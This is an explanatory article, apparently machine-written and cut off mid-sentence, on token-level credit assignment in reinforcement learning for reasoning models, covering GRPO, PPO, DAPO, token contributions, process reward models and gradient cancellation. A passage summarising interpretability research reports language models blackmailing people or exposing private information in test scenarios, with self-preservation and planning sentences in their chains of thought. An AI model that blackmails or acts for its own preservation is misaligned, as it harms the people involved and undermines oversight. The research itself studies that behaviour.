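# Token-level credit in reasoning reinforcement learning: uncertainty and importance ratios as stand-ins for each token's contribution

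## How a reasoning model is trained from one score per answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought, often a very long one, before answering. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and an update makes the text of correct attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely. Each attempt gets one score, but it may contain thousands of tokens (words and word fragments), many of which had no bearing on the result. Researchers working on token-level credit try to identify the tokens that did matter and train on them accordingly. Measuring each token's effect directly takes a lot of compute, because it means restarting the model from many points inside the same answer. Much of the research is therefore on whether a measure that takes almost no extra compute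 can be used instead, either how uncertain the model was when it picked a token or how much more probable the token is under one version of the model than under another.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning is described in terms of states, actions and rewards, and *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions for text generation. The state at step $t$ is the prefix $s_t$, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token $y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself, with parameters $\theta$. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is sampled from these probabilities. The new state is the old prefix with that token appended. When the model emits its end-of-text token, a verifier compares the final answer with the known solution and returns the outcome reward $R$, which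 is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. All earlier steps have a reward of 0. One complete answer sampled this way, including its chain of thought, is called a response or rollout.

This decision problem is simple in that there is no opponent and each choice of token fully determines the text of the next state, but it is difficult because responses are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists output lengths of 13,000 to 24,000 tokens for five models on one mathematics contest, and as many as 77,000 on competitive programming. The reward for a 20,000-token response provides at most one bit of information about all 20,000 token choices together.

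Some of those decisions were more open than others. Entropy measures how open:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. Suppose that at some prefix the model gives "so" a probability of 0.7, "but" 0.2 and "wait" 0.1, with nothing left for the rest of the vocabulary. The entropy is then 0.80 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (A certain choice has entropy 0, an even choice between two tokens 0.69.) This number is a property of the whole distribution. As Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, point out, it is the same whichever token the draw then produces.

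Unlike entropy, surprisal depends on which token is sampled. It is minus the log probability of that token, so in the example it is 0.36 for "so", 1.61 for "but" and 2.30 for "wait". The average of these values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is again 0.80, because entropy is expected surprisal. Both quantities take little extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities they need.

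### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward, here the probability of a correct answer. The obstacle is that the reward comes from sampled text, and one cannot differentiate through a random draw. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way round it. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. That identity turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average over sampled responses, and since the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

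$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more probable after prefix $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ sets the sign and size of the step along that direction. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero leaves the token out of the update. The total probability of the alternatives at that position moves the other way, because probabilities must sum to one.

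In REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method, the advantage is the reward, so correct responses push up the probability of all their tokens and incorrect ones have no effect. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward on that prompt, so that a response is judged relative to what the model normally achieves. A good baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because the gradient of the log probability averages to zero over the tokens the policy might draw, so multiplying it by any number fixed before the draw adds nothing on average.

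### GRPO, step by step

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that most work on token-level credit starts from. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. GRPO first samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. It then scores each one. The original scores came from a trained reward model, whereas later work on reasoning mostly has a fixed rule check the answer. Next it normalises the scores within the group:

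$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

This response advantage goes, unchanged, to every token of response $i$.

In a group of four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (Code that divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead.) If the correct response has 12,000 tokens, each of them receives 1.73, including those in any false start the model later abandoned. If a failed response contains a sound derivation followed by an arithmetic slip in the last line, the derivation and the slip both receive −0.58.

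Normalisation also gives rare outcomes more weight. With three correct responses out of four, each success gets an advantage of 0.58 and the one failure gets −1.73. A single success among sixteen gets 3.87. When all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

### The importance ratio and the clipped update

Sampling long responses is slow, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. The importance ratio tracks the difference, token by token:

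$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

If an update has raised the probability of "but" from 0.20 to 0.25, its ratio is 1.25. Had the probability dropped to 0.15, the ratio would be 0.75. At the first step every ratio is exactly 1, at least on paper. (Some later algorithms form a single ratio for the whole response.)

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the rule that GRPO uses to keep these repeated steps in check. For each token the trainer maximises

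$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ commonly at 0.2. Consider a token whose advantage is 1.73. The expression grows with the ratio until the ratio reaches 1.2 and is flat from there on, so the "but" at 1.25 gets no further push. For a token with advantage −0.58 the flat part lies below 0.8. The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way. If a token with a negative advantage has somehow risen to a ratio of 1.25, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, and the full gradient remains to pull it back.

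The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio but does not bound the ratio itself. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates on other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio further outside the clipping range. Clipping still improved results on seven simulated robotics tasks, where Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with $\epsilon$ at 0.2, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other restraint.

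GRPO averages the clipped terms over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. It also subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution has drifted from that of a reference model.

### What DAPO and PPO do differently

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the group-normalised advantage but makes several other changes. It raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, because the original rule gave unlikely tokens very little room to become more likely. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. DAPO also discards prompts on which the whole group succeeded or failed, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results.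 It penalises responses gradually as they run past a target length, and it drops the KL penalty.

One more change bears directly on individual tokens. Because GRPO averages within each response first, a token in a 10,000-token response carries a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response, even if the two have the same advantage. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group at once, which removes the difference. Within any one response, however, DAPO is just as even-handed as GRPO. (Its rewards are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but after normalisation the advantages come out identical.)

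Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for which Schulman and colleagues devised clipping, can give different credit to tokens in the same response. It trains a second network, the value network, to predict from any prefix how much reward is still to come. Suppose this network predicts a 0.4 chance of success before a certain token and 0.6 after it, and the response turns out correct, earning a reward of 1. At one extreme of a setting, PPO credits the token with the change in the prediction, 0.2, and at the other with the final reward minus the earlier prediction, 0.6. In practice PPO blends such estimates, and the setting controls how heavily it relies on predictions from later in the response.

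All of this depends on the value network's predictions being accurate. *DeepSeekMath* gave two reasons for doing without the network. It is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds substantial memory and computation. And when only the last token receives a reward, it is hard to train the network to predict accurately at every earlier token. GRPO's group average needs far less memory and computation, but it estimates the chance of success only once, at the prompt, and is not updated as the response is generated.

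### How the experiments keep score

Researchers studying token-level credit mostly train open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics. They most often test them on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. The two exams given each year have 30 problems in total, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a program can check it. The test is now too easy to separate the best systems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists five models that all scored between 93% and 96% on AIME 2025, but smaller models have more room to improve.

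AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have thirty problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model that samples its answers will solve different problems on different runs. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), repeated runs of one unchanged 32-billion-parameter model scored from 60% to 80% on AIME 2024 and from 43% to 70% on AIME 2025. The usual remedy is to report avg@32, which *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the mean accuracy over 32 independent responses to each problem. The AIME 2024 runs have a standard deviation of about six points, so averaging 32 of them would leave roughly one point of sampling noise. Averaging would not reduce the differences between one training run and another.

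*DAPO* adds its changes to GRPO one at a time and reports a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 after each. Plain GRPO reached 30, and the complete algorithm reached 50. The last change, discarding groups whose answers all received the same score, added eight points. Averaging the loss over all tokens at once added one point, which is about the size of the noise, although *DAPO* reports that this change also made training steadier.

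The other common measure, pass@32, is the share of problems that at least one of 32 responses solves. A problem that the model gets right 5% of the time counts on average as 0.05 of a solved problem in avg@32, but has an 81% chance of counting as fully solved in pass@32. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scores 50% on AIME 2024 with one response per problem and 83% with 32. A training method can improve one of the two measures without improving the other.

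### The credit assignment problem

The problem of dividing credit for an outcome among the many decisions that led to it is much older than language models. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that each success in a game such as chess rests on a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but thought this would work only if the decisions were sufficiently independent. GRPO divides credit equally among the tokens of a response, even though the choice at token 50 can determine the options at token 5,000.

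## What it means for a token to contribute to the outcome

Reinforcement learning usually measures how much credit a decision deserves by comparing the chance of success just before it with the chance just after. Dividing credit equally ignores this difference. For text, one can estimate the chance of success at any prefix by having the model finish from there many times and counting the fraction of right answers.

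### Value before and after a token

The value of a prefix is the probability that the current policy, continuing from it, ends with the correct answer:

$$V_t = P(R = 1 \mid s_t)$$

The action value $Q(s_t, x)$ is the same probability once the model has also written the token $x$. Since the model draws the next token from its own distribution, $V_t$ is the average of the action values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The contribution of the token that the model in fact drew is

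$$\delta_t = Q(s_t, y_t) - V_t$$

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, call this the token's credit increment, and Li and colleagues treat it as the ideal token-level advantage. The contributions average to zero over all the tokens the policy might have drawn at a position, because $V_t$ is the average of the action values. Each token is therefore measured against what the model would otherwise have tended to write at that point, not against writing nothing.

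Contributions also add up along a response. Appending $y_t$ to $s_t$ gives $s_{t+1}$, and nothing else happens in between, so $Q(s_t, y_t) = V_{t+1}$ and $\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$. After the last token $T$ the outcome is certain, which makes $V_{T+1}$ equal to $R$. In the sum, every intermediate value then appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t = (V_2 - V_1) + (V_3 - V_2) + \dots + (R - V_T) = R - V_1$$

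Li and colleagues describe $R - V_1$ as a credit budget. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, the tokens of a correct response share 0.7 between them and those of an incorrect one share −0.3. (Bayes' theorem gives a second route to the same numbers, since $V_{t+1}/V_t$ equals the token's probability among successful continuations divided by its probability among all of them.)

The cancellation works for any stretch of text, so the contributions of the tokens in a sentence add up to the change in value across the sentence. This is useful because many experiments restart the model only at sentence breaks. For example, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied how an 8-billion-parameter model screens job applicants, and measured a sentence's effect as the probability of a "yes" after it minus the probability before it.

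### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model answers an algebra problem in three tokens. The first is "So" or "Thus", with equal probability, and has no effect on the later tokens. The second is "factor" or "expand", again with equal probability. The third is the answer, a digit. The model gets the digit right 90% of the time after "factor" but only 10% after "expand".

The value is 0.5 at the start and after the first token. "Factor" raises it to 0.9, while "expand" lowers it to 0.1. The digit then takes it to 1 or 0.

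| Response | Probability | δ of token 1 | δ of token 2 | δ of token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So/Thus, factor, right digit | 0.45 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| So/Thus, factor, wrong digit | 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| So/Thus, expand, right digit | 0.05 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| So/Thus, expand, wrong digit | 0.45 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

"Factor" contributes 0.4 whether or not the final answer is correct, because later tokens don't change how much it raised the probability of success. One in ten correct responses contains "expand", even though that token's contribution is negative. The right digit contributes 0.1 or 0.9, depending on how likely the model already was to write it.

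### The forking value of a position

The contribution $\delta$ belongs to a token that the model has already drawn. Zhao and colleagues also define a number for the position before the draw, the forking value. It is the variance of the action value over the tokens that the policy might choose:

$$\nu_t = \sum_x \pi(x \mid s_t)\,\big(Q(s_t, x) - V_t\big)^2$$

This is the average of $\delta_t^2$ at that prefix. It is large when the tokens the model is likely to pick next lead to very different chances of success.

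Forking values have a fixed total too, although only on average. By the telescoping sum, $R - V_1$ equals the sum of the contributions, so the variance of the reward is the average of that sum squared. Squaring produces terms $\delta_t^2$ and cross terms $\delta_t\delta_u$ for pairs of positions. Take $t$ to be the earlier position. By the time the response reaches position $u$, $\delta_t$ is a fixed number, and $\delta_u$ averages to zero over the possible next tokens. Their product therefore averages to zero as well, and only the squares remain:

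$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\nu_t] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[\delta_t^2] = \operatorname{Var}(R) = V_1(1 - V_1)$$

The last step uses the variance of a quantity that is 1 with probability $V_1$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, the first token has a forking value of 0. The second token's options both lie 0.4 from the average, so its forking value is 0.4² = 0.16. The digit has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on either branch. The total is 0.25, which matches the variance of 0.5 × 0.5 for a problem that the model solves half the time.

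The forking values sum to exactly 0.25 on every response in the example only because the numbers are symmetric. If the digit after "expand" were always wrong, the starting value would be 0.45, and the forking values would sum to 0.2925 on responses that go through "factor" and 0.2025 on those that go through "expand". The average of these two sums is 0.2475, which equals 0.45 × 0.55.

Zhao and colleagues derive a similar limit for a single position. Because action values lie between 0 and 1 and average to $V_t$, the forking value $\nu_t$ cannot exceed $V_t(1 - V_t)$. Once the model has a 98% chance of success, no position has a forking value above 0.0196, however hesitant the wording. Below that limit, the forking value depends on where the options lead. Tokens 1 and 2 of the example are both even choices between two words, but one has a forking value of 0 and the other 0.16. Zhao and colleagues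 therefore write $\nu_t$ as the product of the chance that two sampled tokens differ and the consequence if they do.

### What the comparison leaves to choose

The definition of $\delta$ fixes several things that one could have fixed differently. Zhang's survey sets them out in one formula. Let $u$ be the unit of interest, which may be a token, a sentence or a tool call. Let $a$ be what the model wrote there, and $a'$ a replacement drawn from a declared reference distribution $q_u$. Write $S_\rho(z, a)$ for the average reward when $a$ follows the state $z$ and the response carries on under the conditions $\rho$. The contrast is then

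$$\Delta_u = S_\rho(z, a) - \sum_{a'} q_u(a')\, S_\rho(z, a')$$

Both branches must start from the same state $z$. $\rho$ covers everything that follows: which policy continues, how far it may go, what checks the answer, and how randomness enters. Different choices define different quantities, and Zhang objects to calling all of them "credit". The token contribution $\delta$ is the special case in which the unit is one token, the reference is the policy's own next-token distribution, and the current policy continues both branches.

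A common variant compares the sampled token with one named alternative. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, subtracts the success rate after the best alternative token from the success rate after the token that the model wrote. For "factor" against "expand" this gives 0.8, twice the contribution, because $\delta$ also takes in the half of all draws in which the model would have written "factor" anyway. Writing $\bar{Q}$ for the average action value of all the other tokens, one can rearrange the definition to make this visible:

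$$\delta_t = \big(1 - \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\big)\big(Q(s_t, y_t) - \bar{Q}\big)$$

If training raises the probability of "factor" to 0.99, its contribution drops from 0.4 to 0.008, and that of "expand" drops from −0.4 to −0.79. The difference between the two contributions stays at 0.8. So a token's contribution can fall almost to zero during training even though the expected outcome after choosing it hasn't changed.

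It also matters whether the model might have written the replacement itself. Macar and colleagues tested this outside mathematics, in scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences into the chain of thought that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other chains of thought had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets the behaviour disappeared. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit what came before. A comparison with an implausible replacement can therefore show little difference because the model ignored the replacement, even at a point where its own choice mattered a lot.

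A token's contribution also depends on which policy completes the solution after it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) measures a step's progress under a second model, called the prover. A very strong prover finishes correctly from any step, good or bad, and a very weak one fails from nearly every step, so in both cases every step's contribution is near zero. One way to build a prover is to let the original model try $K$ times and keep the best attempt. If a scorer can always spot a correct answer, this turns a success probability $p$ into $1 - (1-p)^K$. In the example, the gap in success probability between "factor" and "expand" is 0.8 with one attempt, 0.66 with the best of four and 0.005 with the best of fifty. On a problem where the two words led to success only 0.9% and 0.1% of the time, extra attempts would instead widen the gap, from 0.008 with one attempt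 to about 0.5 with a hundred.

A token's contribution also depends on parts of the protocol that are easy to overlook, such as the length limit. Zhao and colleagues stop a response at 20,480 tokens and mark it wrong if it has no answer. Under that rule, a token that opens a long digression may contribute negatively, though without the limit the digression might have led to a correct answer. Matching the starting state also takes some care. Matteson finds that feeding the text of a prefix back into a model does not exactly restore the numerical state in which the model wrote it, and that this changes some estimates.

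Zhang shows that if both branches start from the same restored state and share the rest of the protocol, their average difference is an unbiased estimate of the contrast. When neither such reruns nor strong assumptions about logged data are available, Zhang counts learned critics, judges and policy ratios as proxies until someone calibrates them against continuations.

### Correct steps and repaired mistakes

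A step can be correct and still have a negative contribution. In the example, expanding the product is valid algebra, and its contribution is −0.4 only because this model tends to make mistakes afterwards. The same step would not have a negative contribution for a more careful model.

This difference has been a problem for research on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Human labels for steps are expensive, so developers often label a step by sampling continuations from it. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared such labels with human judgements of whether each step was correct. They sampled continuations with seven open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and accepted a step if at least one continuation reached the right answer. The labels agreed with the human ones on 61% to 67% of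 steps, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. This is partly because the rule is lenient. With eight continuations per step, as in Xie and colleagues' training data, a prefix with a 10% chance of success passes 57% of the time. But sampling more continuations would not remove the two kinds of error they describe, in which the model recovers from a wrong step or makes a mistake after a right one. According to *SCAN* (2025), these labels estimate the potential of the model that completes the solution, and that model makes mistakes of its own.

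Xie and colleagues treat this as noise, because the correctness of a step should not depend on which model continues from it. They used a language model to find continuations that explicitly retracted the step, and counted those as failures. For one of the seven models, agreement with the human labels rose from 61% to 68%, and to 71% with a larger model as the judge. Setlur and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that the reward for a step should measure progress, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer.

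Neither group's view is better overall, because they use the scores for different purposes. Someone checking a proof needs to know whether its steps are correct, while training a model to reach right answers more often requires knowing which choices changed the probability of a right answer. A valid step may well have lowered that probability.

Setlur and colleagues also warn against scoring steps by the chance of success itself. A search that ranks steps by $Q$ can keep a step that lowered the chance by 0.05 from a promising prefix and discard one that raised it by 0.20 from a poor prefix.

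Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, trace a mistake and its correction through one response to the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The 14-billion-parameter model first calculates 20, from five digits of four bits each. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. When Bogdan and colleagues restarted the model 100 times from each sentence, its accuracy declined steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, where the response follows the mistaken approach. Accuracy jumped at sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal first. The model then computes 419,430, gets 19 bits, identifies the conflict with its earlier answer, and explains at sentence 66 that leading zeros do not count.

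The sentences that led towards 20 have a negative total contribution, and sentence 13 has a large positive one. How negative a mistake's contribution is depends on how reliably the model detects the mistake. Suppose the value is 0.8 before a mistake, and the model detects the mistake half the time. Detection restores the value to 0.8, and otherwise the model fails. The mistake then contributes −0.4, and the token that reveals the detection contributes 0.4. If the model always detected this mistake, both contributions would be zero, even though the mistake would be just as wrong. If the continuing policy were replaced by one that never checks its work, the same mistake would contribute −0.8.

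### Steps the answer needs

Suppose now that the model always writes the right digit after "factor". The value is already 1 before the digit, so the digit's contribution is 0. The answer still depends completely on that digit, since a wrong one would lower the value to 0, a contrast of 1. The zero contribution does no harm in training, because the token already has probability 1 and no update can raise it. But it would be badly misleading as a measure of how much the answer depends on the digit.

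Bogdan and colleagues point out that a whole sentence, too, can be necessary for an answer and still shift the odds very little, because the model produces it consistently. They compared two protocols on twenty responses to ten competition-style problems. When they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, sentences that carry out calculations had the largest effect. When they let the model continue reasoning, either from the original sentence or from a replacement with a different meaning, sentences that make a plan or express doubt had a larger effect than calculations. A likely reason is that the calculation will follow once the plan is there, so its result is missing only if one cuts the model off. Forcing an immediate answer also missed the importance of sentence 13 in the binary-digits problem, since at that point the model had a better plan but not yet a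 better answer.

Another approach is to delete a step and check whether the model still reaches the same answer. Zhang describes a training method, SPRO, that credits each step with the drop in success when it is masked. But if the model derives the same fact twice in a response, deleting either derivation may not reduce success, so neither gets credit. Under $\delta$, the first derivation gets credit for whatever it added, and the second gets little because the value has already risen. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar problem. Removing single steps, or altering the model's internal activations for them, revealed little about the steps' roles. The researchers attribute this to the model recovering the answer from other steps.

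Macar and colleagues found that models often restate a deleted idea, so they resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. In the blackmail scenarios, the immediate effect of replacing a sentence was about the same for all kinds of sentence. When they looked only at continuations in which the idea never returned, planning sentences had clearly larger effects, and sentences about self-preservation had almost none. The immediate effect is closer to what $\delta$ measures, so a plan that the model would soon have restated has a small contribution, even if the outcome would be quite different if the plan never appeared.

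We also can't tell how much a token contributed by reading the text, even though the remarks about self-preservation look like the motive for the blackmail. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people with university degrees to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal would change a given later sentence. Over 50 questions they were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only about 40% of the time. The study tested effects on later sentences, not on the final answer, and used problems simple enough that both models solved all of them. Still, picking one influential sentence from four should be easier than judging how much each token changed the odds.

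## What equal credit for every token gets right, and what reweighting changes

Although GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, its average update is the one that exact token contributions would produce. Individual updates are noisier, however. Reweighting the tokens can reduce this noise, but may also change the direction of the average update.

### Why the shared advantage is right on average

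Suppose the responses come from the current policy, and take the advantage to be $R - V_1$, leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation. As the sum of all the contributions, the credit that token $t$ receives splits into three parts:

$$R - V_1 = \sum_{u<t}\delta_u + \delta_t + \sum_{u>t}\delta_u$$

The update multiplies this credit by the token's gradient, $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. The contributions of earlier tokens are fixed numbers by the time the model draws token $t$, so they act like a baseline and add nothing on average. The contributions of later tokens average to zero whichever token the model draws at $t$. Only the token's own contribution is left:

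$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V_1)\, g_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_t\, g_t\big]$$

Zhao and colleagues show that GRPO's group-normalised advantage, averaged over the other responses in the group, is still $R - V_1$ times a positive number that depends only on the prompt. The normalisation therefore gives some prompts more weight than others, but doesn't change the direction of each prompt's update.

In the three-token algebra problem, equal credit is right on average but can be wrong in a single response. The model starts with an even chance of success, so $R - V_1$ is 0.5 for a correct response and −0.5 for a wrong one. Nine out of ten responses with "factor" succeed, so its average credit is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, which equals its contribution. "So" comes before success and failure equally often, so its credit averages zero. But when the model writes "factor" and then the wrong digit,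 "factor" receives −0.5, even though it raised the chance of success. An update on that response alone would make the better method less likely.

Failed responses contain many correct steps. In *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model split responses to 500 competition-style problems into steps and judged each step without knowing whether the final answer was right. It judged 51.5% of the steps in failed responses correct and 6.6% of the steps in successful responses wrong. These figures only suggest how often the shared advantage has the wrong sign for a token, because a correct step may still have lowered the chance of success, as "expand" does.

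The size of the noise follows from the variance identity. If a model solves a problem half the time and always writes 10,000 tokens, the average token accounts for 1/10,000 of the reward variance of 0.25, or 0.000025. A typical contribution is the square root of this, 0.005, but each token receives credit of 0.5 or −0.5, a hundred times as large. The difference comes from the other 9,999 tokens. With outcomes alone, one would have to average about 10,000 responses that make the same choice after the same prefix just to reduce the noise to the size of the contribution.

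In practice tokens contribute unevenly, so a few have a much higher signal-to-noise ratio than this and most have a lower one. The noise does little harm where the model gave its chosen token a probability close to 1, because the gradient there is close to zero. It matters most where the model splits probability between options that lead to the same chance of success.

### How a batch sorts credit by itself

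A trainer updates on many responses at once, so some of the misplaced credit cancels. Suppose a batch has 40 responses to the algebra problem, in exactly the expected proportions. "So" and "Thus" open 20 each. After "So", ten responses continue with "factor", of which nine succeed, and ten continue with "expand", of which one succeeds. The advantages on "factor" add up to 9 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 4, and those on "expand" to −4. All ten copies of "factor" follow the same prefix, so they share one probability, which goes up even though one copy is in a failed response. The advantages on "So" add up to zero.

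Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove this in general. When several responses in a group begin with the same tokens, GRPO's update is identical to one that gives those tokens the average reward of those responses, relative to the group's average. Averaging over the responses that share a prefix is a small replay experiment, since they are independent continuations of it. The proof assumes one gradient step per batch and a loss averaged over all tokens, as in DAPO.

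How much this helps depends on how long the shared beginnings are. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of six responses, and all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained responses with a shared beginning. But a group counts even if only two responses share a few opening words. The shared portion grew as training went on and the model became more repetitive. In long responses sampled with some randomness, most tokens still come after the response has diverged from all the others, and for those tokens the theorem reduces to the plain outcome reward.

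Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, argue that credit also cancels between different prefixes. They recorded the log probability of every token in a batch before and after a GRPO step, using models with 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Nearly half the tokens became less likely although their response had a positive advantage, or more likely although it had a negative one. The shares of tokens that became more and less likely were about the same in successful and failed responses. Most of this "token flipping" disappeared when they trained only on the successful responses.

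The explanation starts from the fact that all tokens share the model's parameters. To a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ on a batch of $N$ tokens changes the log probability of token $j$ by

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big)$$

Only the first term depends on the token's own advantage. The sum adds the effects of all other tokens, each in proportion to the coupling kernel $\langle g_j, g_k\rangle$, the overlap between the two tokens' gradients. Cheng and colleagues approximate the kernel using only the model's last layer, where it is the similarity of the two internal states multiplied by a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. This factor is usually close to zero for different words and roughly $(1-p)(1-p')$ for two occurrences of the same word with probabilities $p$ and $p'$. For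 two uses of "wait", it is 0.81 if each had a probability of 0.1 and 0.0025 if each had a probability of 0.95. Tokens therefore mostly affect other occurrences of the same word in similar contexts, when the model gave the word a low probability both times.

To test this, they left selected tokens out of the loss and measured how that changed the probability of another token. Randomly chosen tokens would have raised its probability in 50% of cases. For other occurrences of the same word that the model had also predicted with low confidence, the rate was 75%. For tokens with only one of these two properties, the rates were 66% and 43%. The test used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam's first step mostly discards the size of each gradient. The last-layer approximation is also fairly rough, since updating only that layer moved a token's probability in the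 same direction as a full update about 70% of the time.

The cancellation argument combines this coupling with the way GRPO sets advantages, which add up to zero within each group. Let $m_i$ measure how strongly response $i$ pushes the parameters in some direction, for example towards writing "therefore" more often, and let $\bar m$ be the group average. The combined push is

$$\sum_i A_i m_i = \sum_i A_i (m_i - \bar m)$$

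A direction equally common in successful and failed responses cancels out, while one more common in successful responses remains. Cheng and colleagues found that training on successes alone mostly boosted formatting and template words, whereas the full update shifted towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions. When they replayed continuations, tokens whose probability had risen had higher value on average than those whose probability had fallen.

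However, the combined push is a covariance, and a group of eight responses gives a poor estimate of it. A word that happens to appear in three of the four successes and one of the four failures gets a boost whether or not it helped. The coupling also pools uses of a word that the model represents similarly, so a "wait" that led to a correction shares its credit with one that didn't. Cancellation brings a batch closer to the correct average update than any single response, but it doesn't remove the noise.

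Cheng and colleagues also changed how the trainer forms its batches. Training software often splits a large batch into smaller ones and takes a gradient step on each, which can separate responses to the same prompt. When this happens, the advantages of those responses no longer add up to zero within a step, and a later step can't fully correct this because the policy has changed. One change keeps all responses to a prompt in the same step, and the other collects responses until successes and failures are both well represented.

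Together the changes raised the average score over six mathematics benchmarks from 31.9 to 36.1 for the smallest model, from 49.1 to 50.8 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.8 to 45.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training of the 7-billion model collapsed without the changes, so part of its gain comes from avoiding the collapse. Balancing successes and failures also changes which responses the model learns from. The gains are consistent with the idea that cancellation matters, but less noise or better training data could also produce them.

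### Whether outcome rewards are inherently harder to learn from

If noise is the only cost of a shared score, more data should make up for it, and the question becomes how much more. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded attempts that show only the total reward of each. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, and then trains as though it had observed those step rewards. With $n$ attempts of $H$ steps each, the error in judging a new policy is at most of the order of

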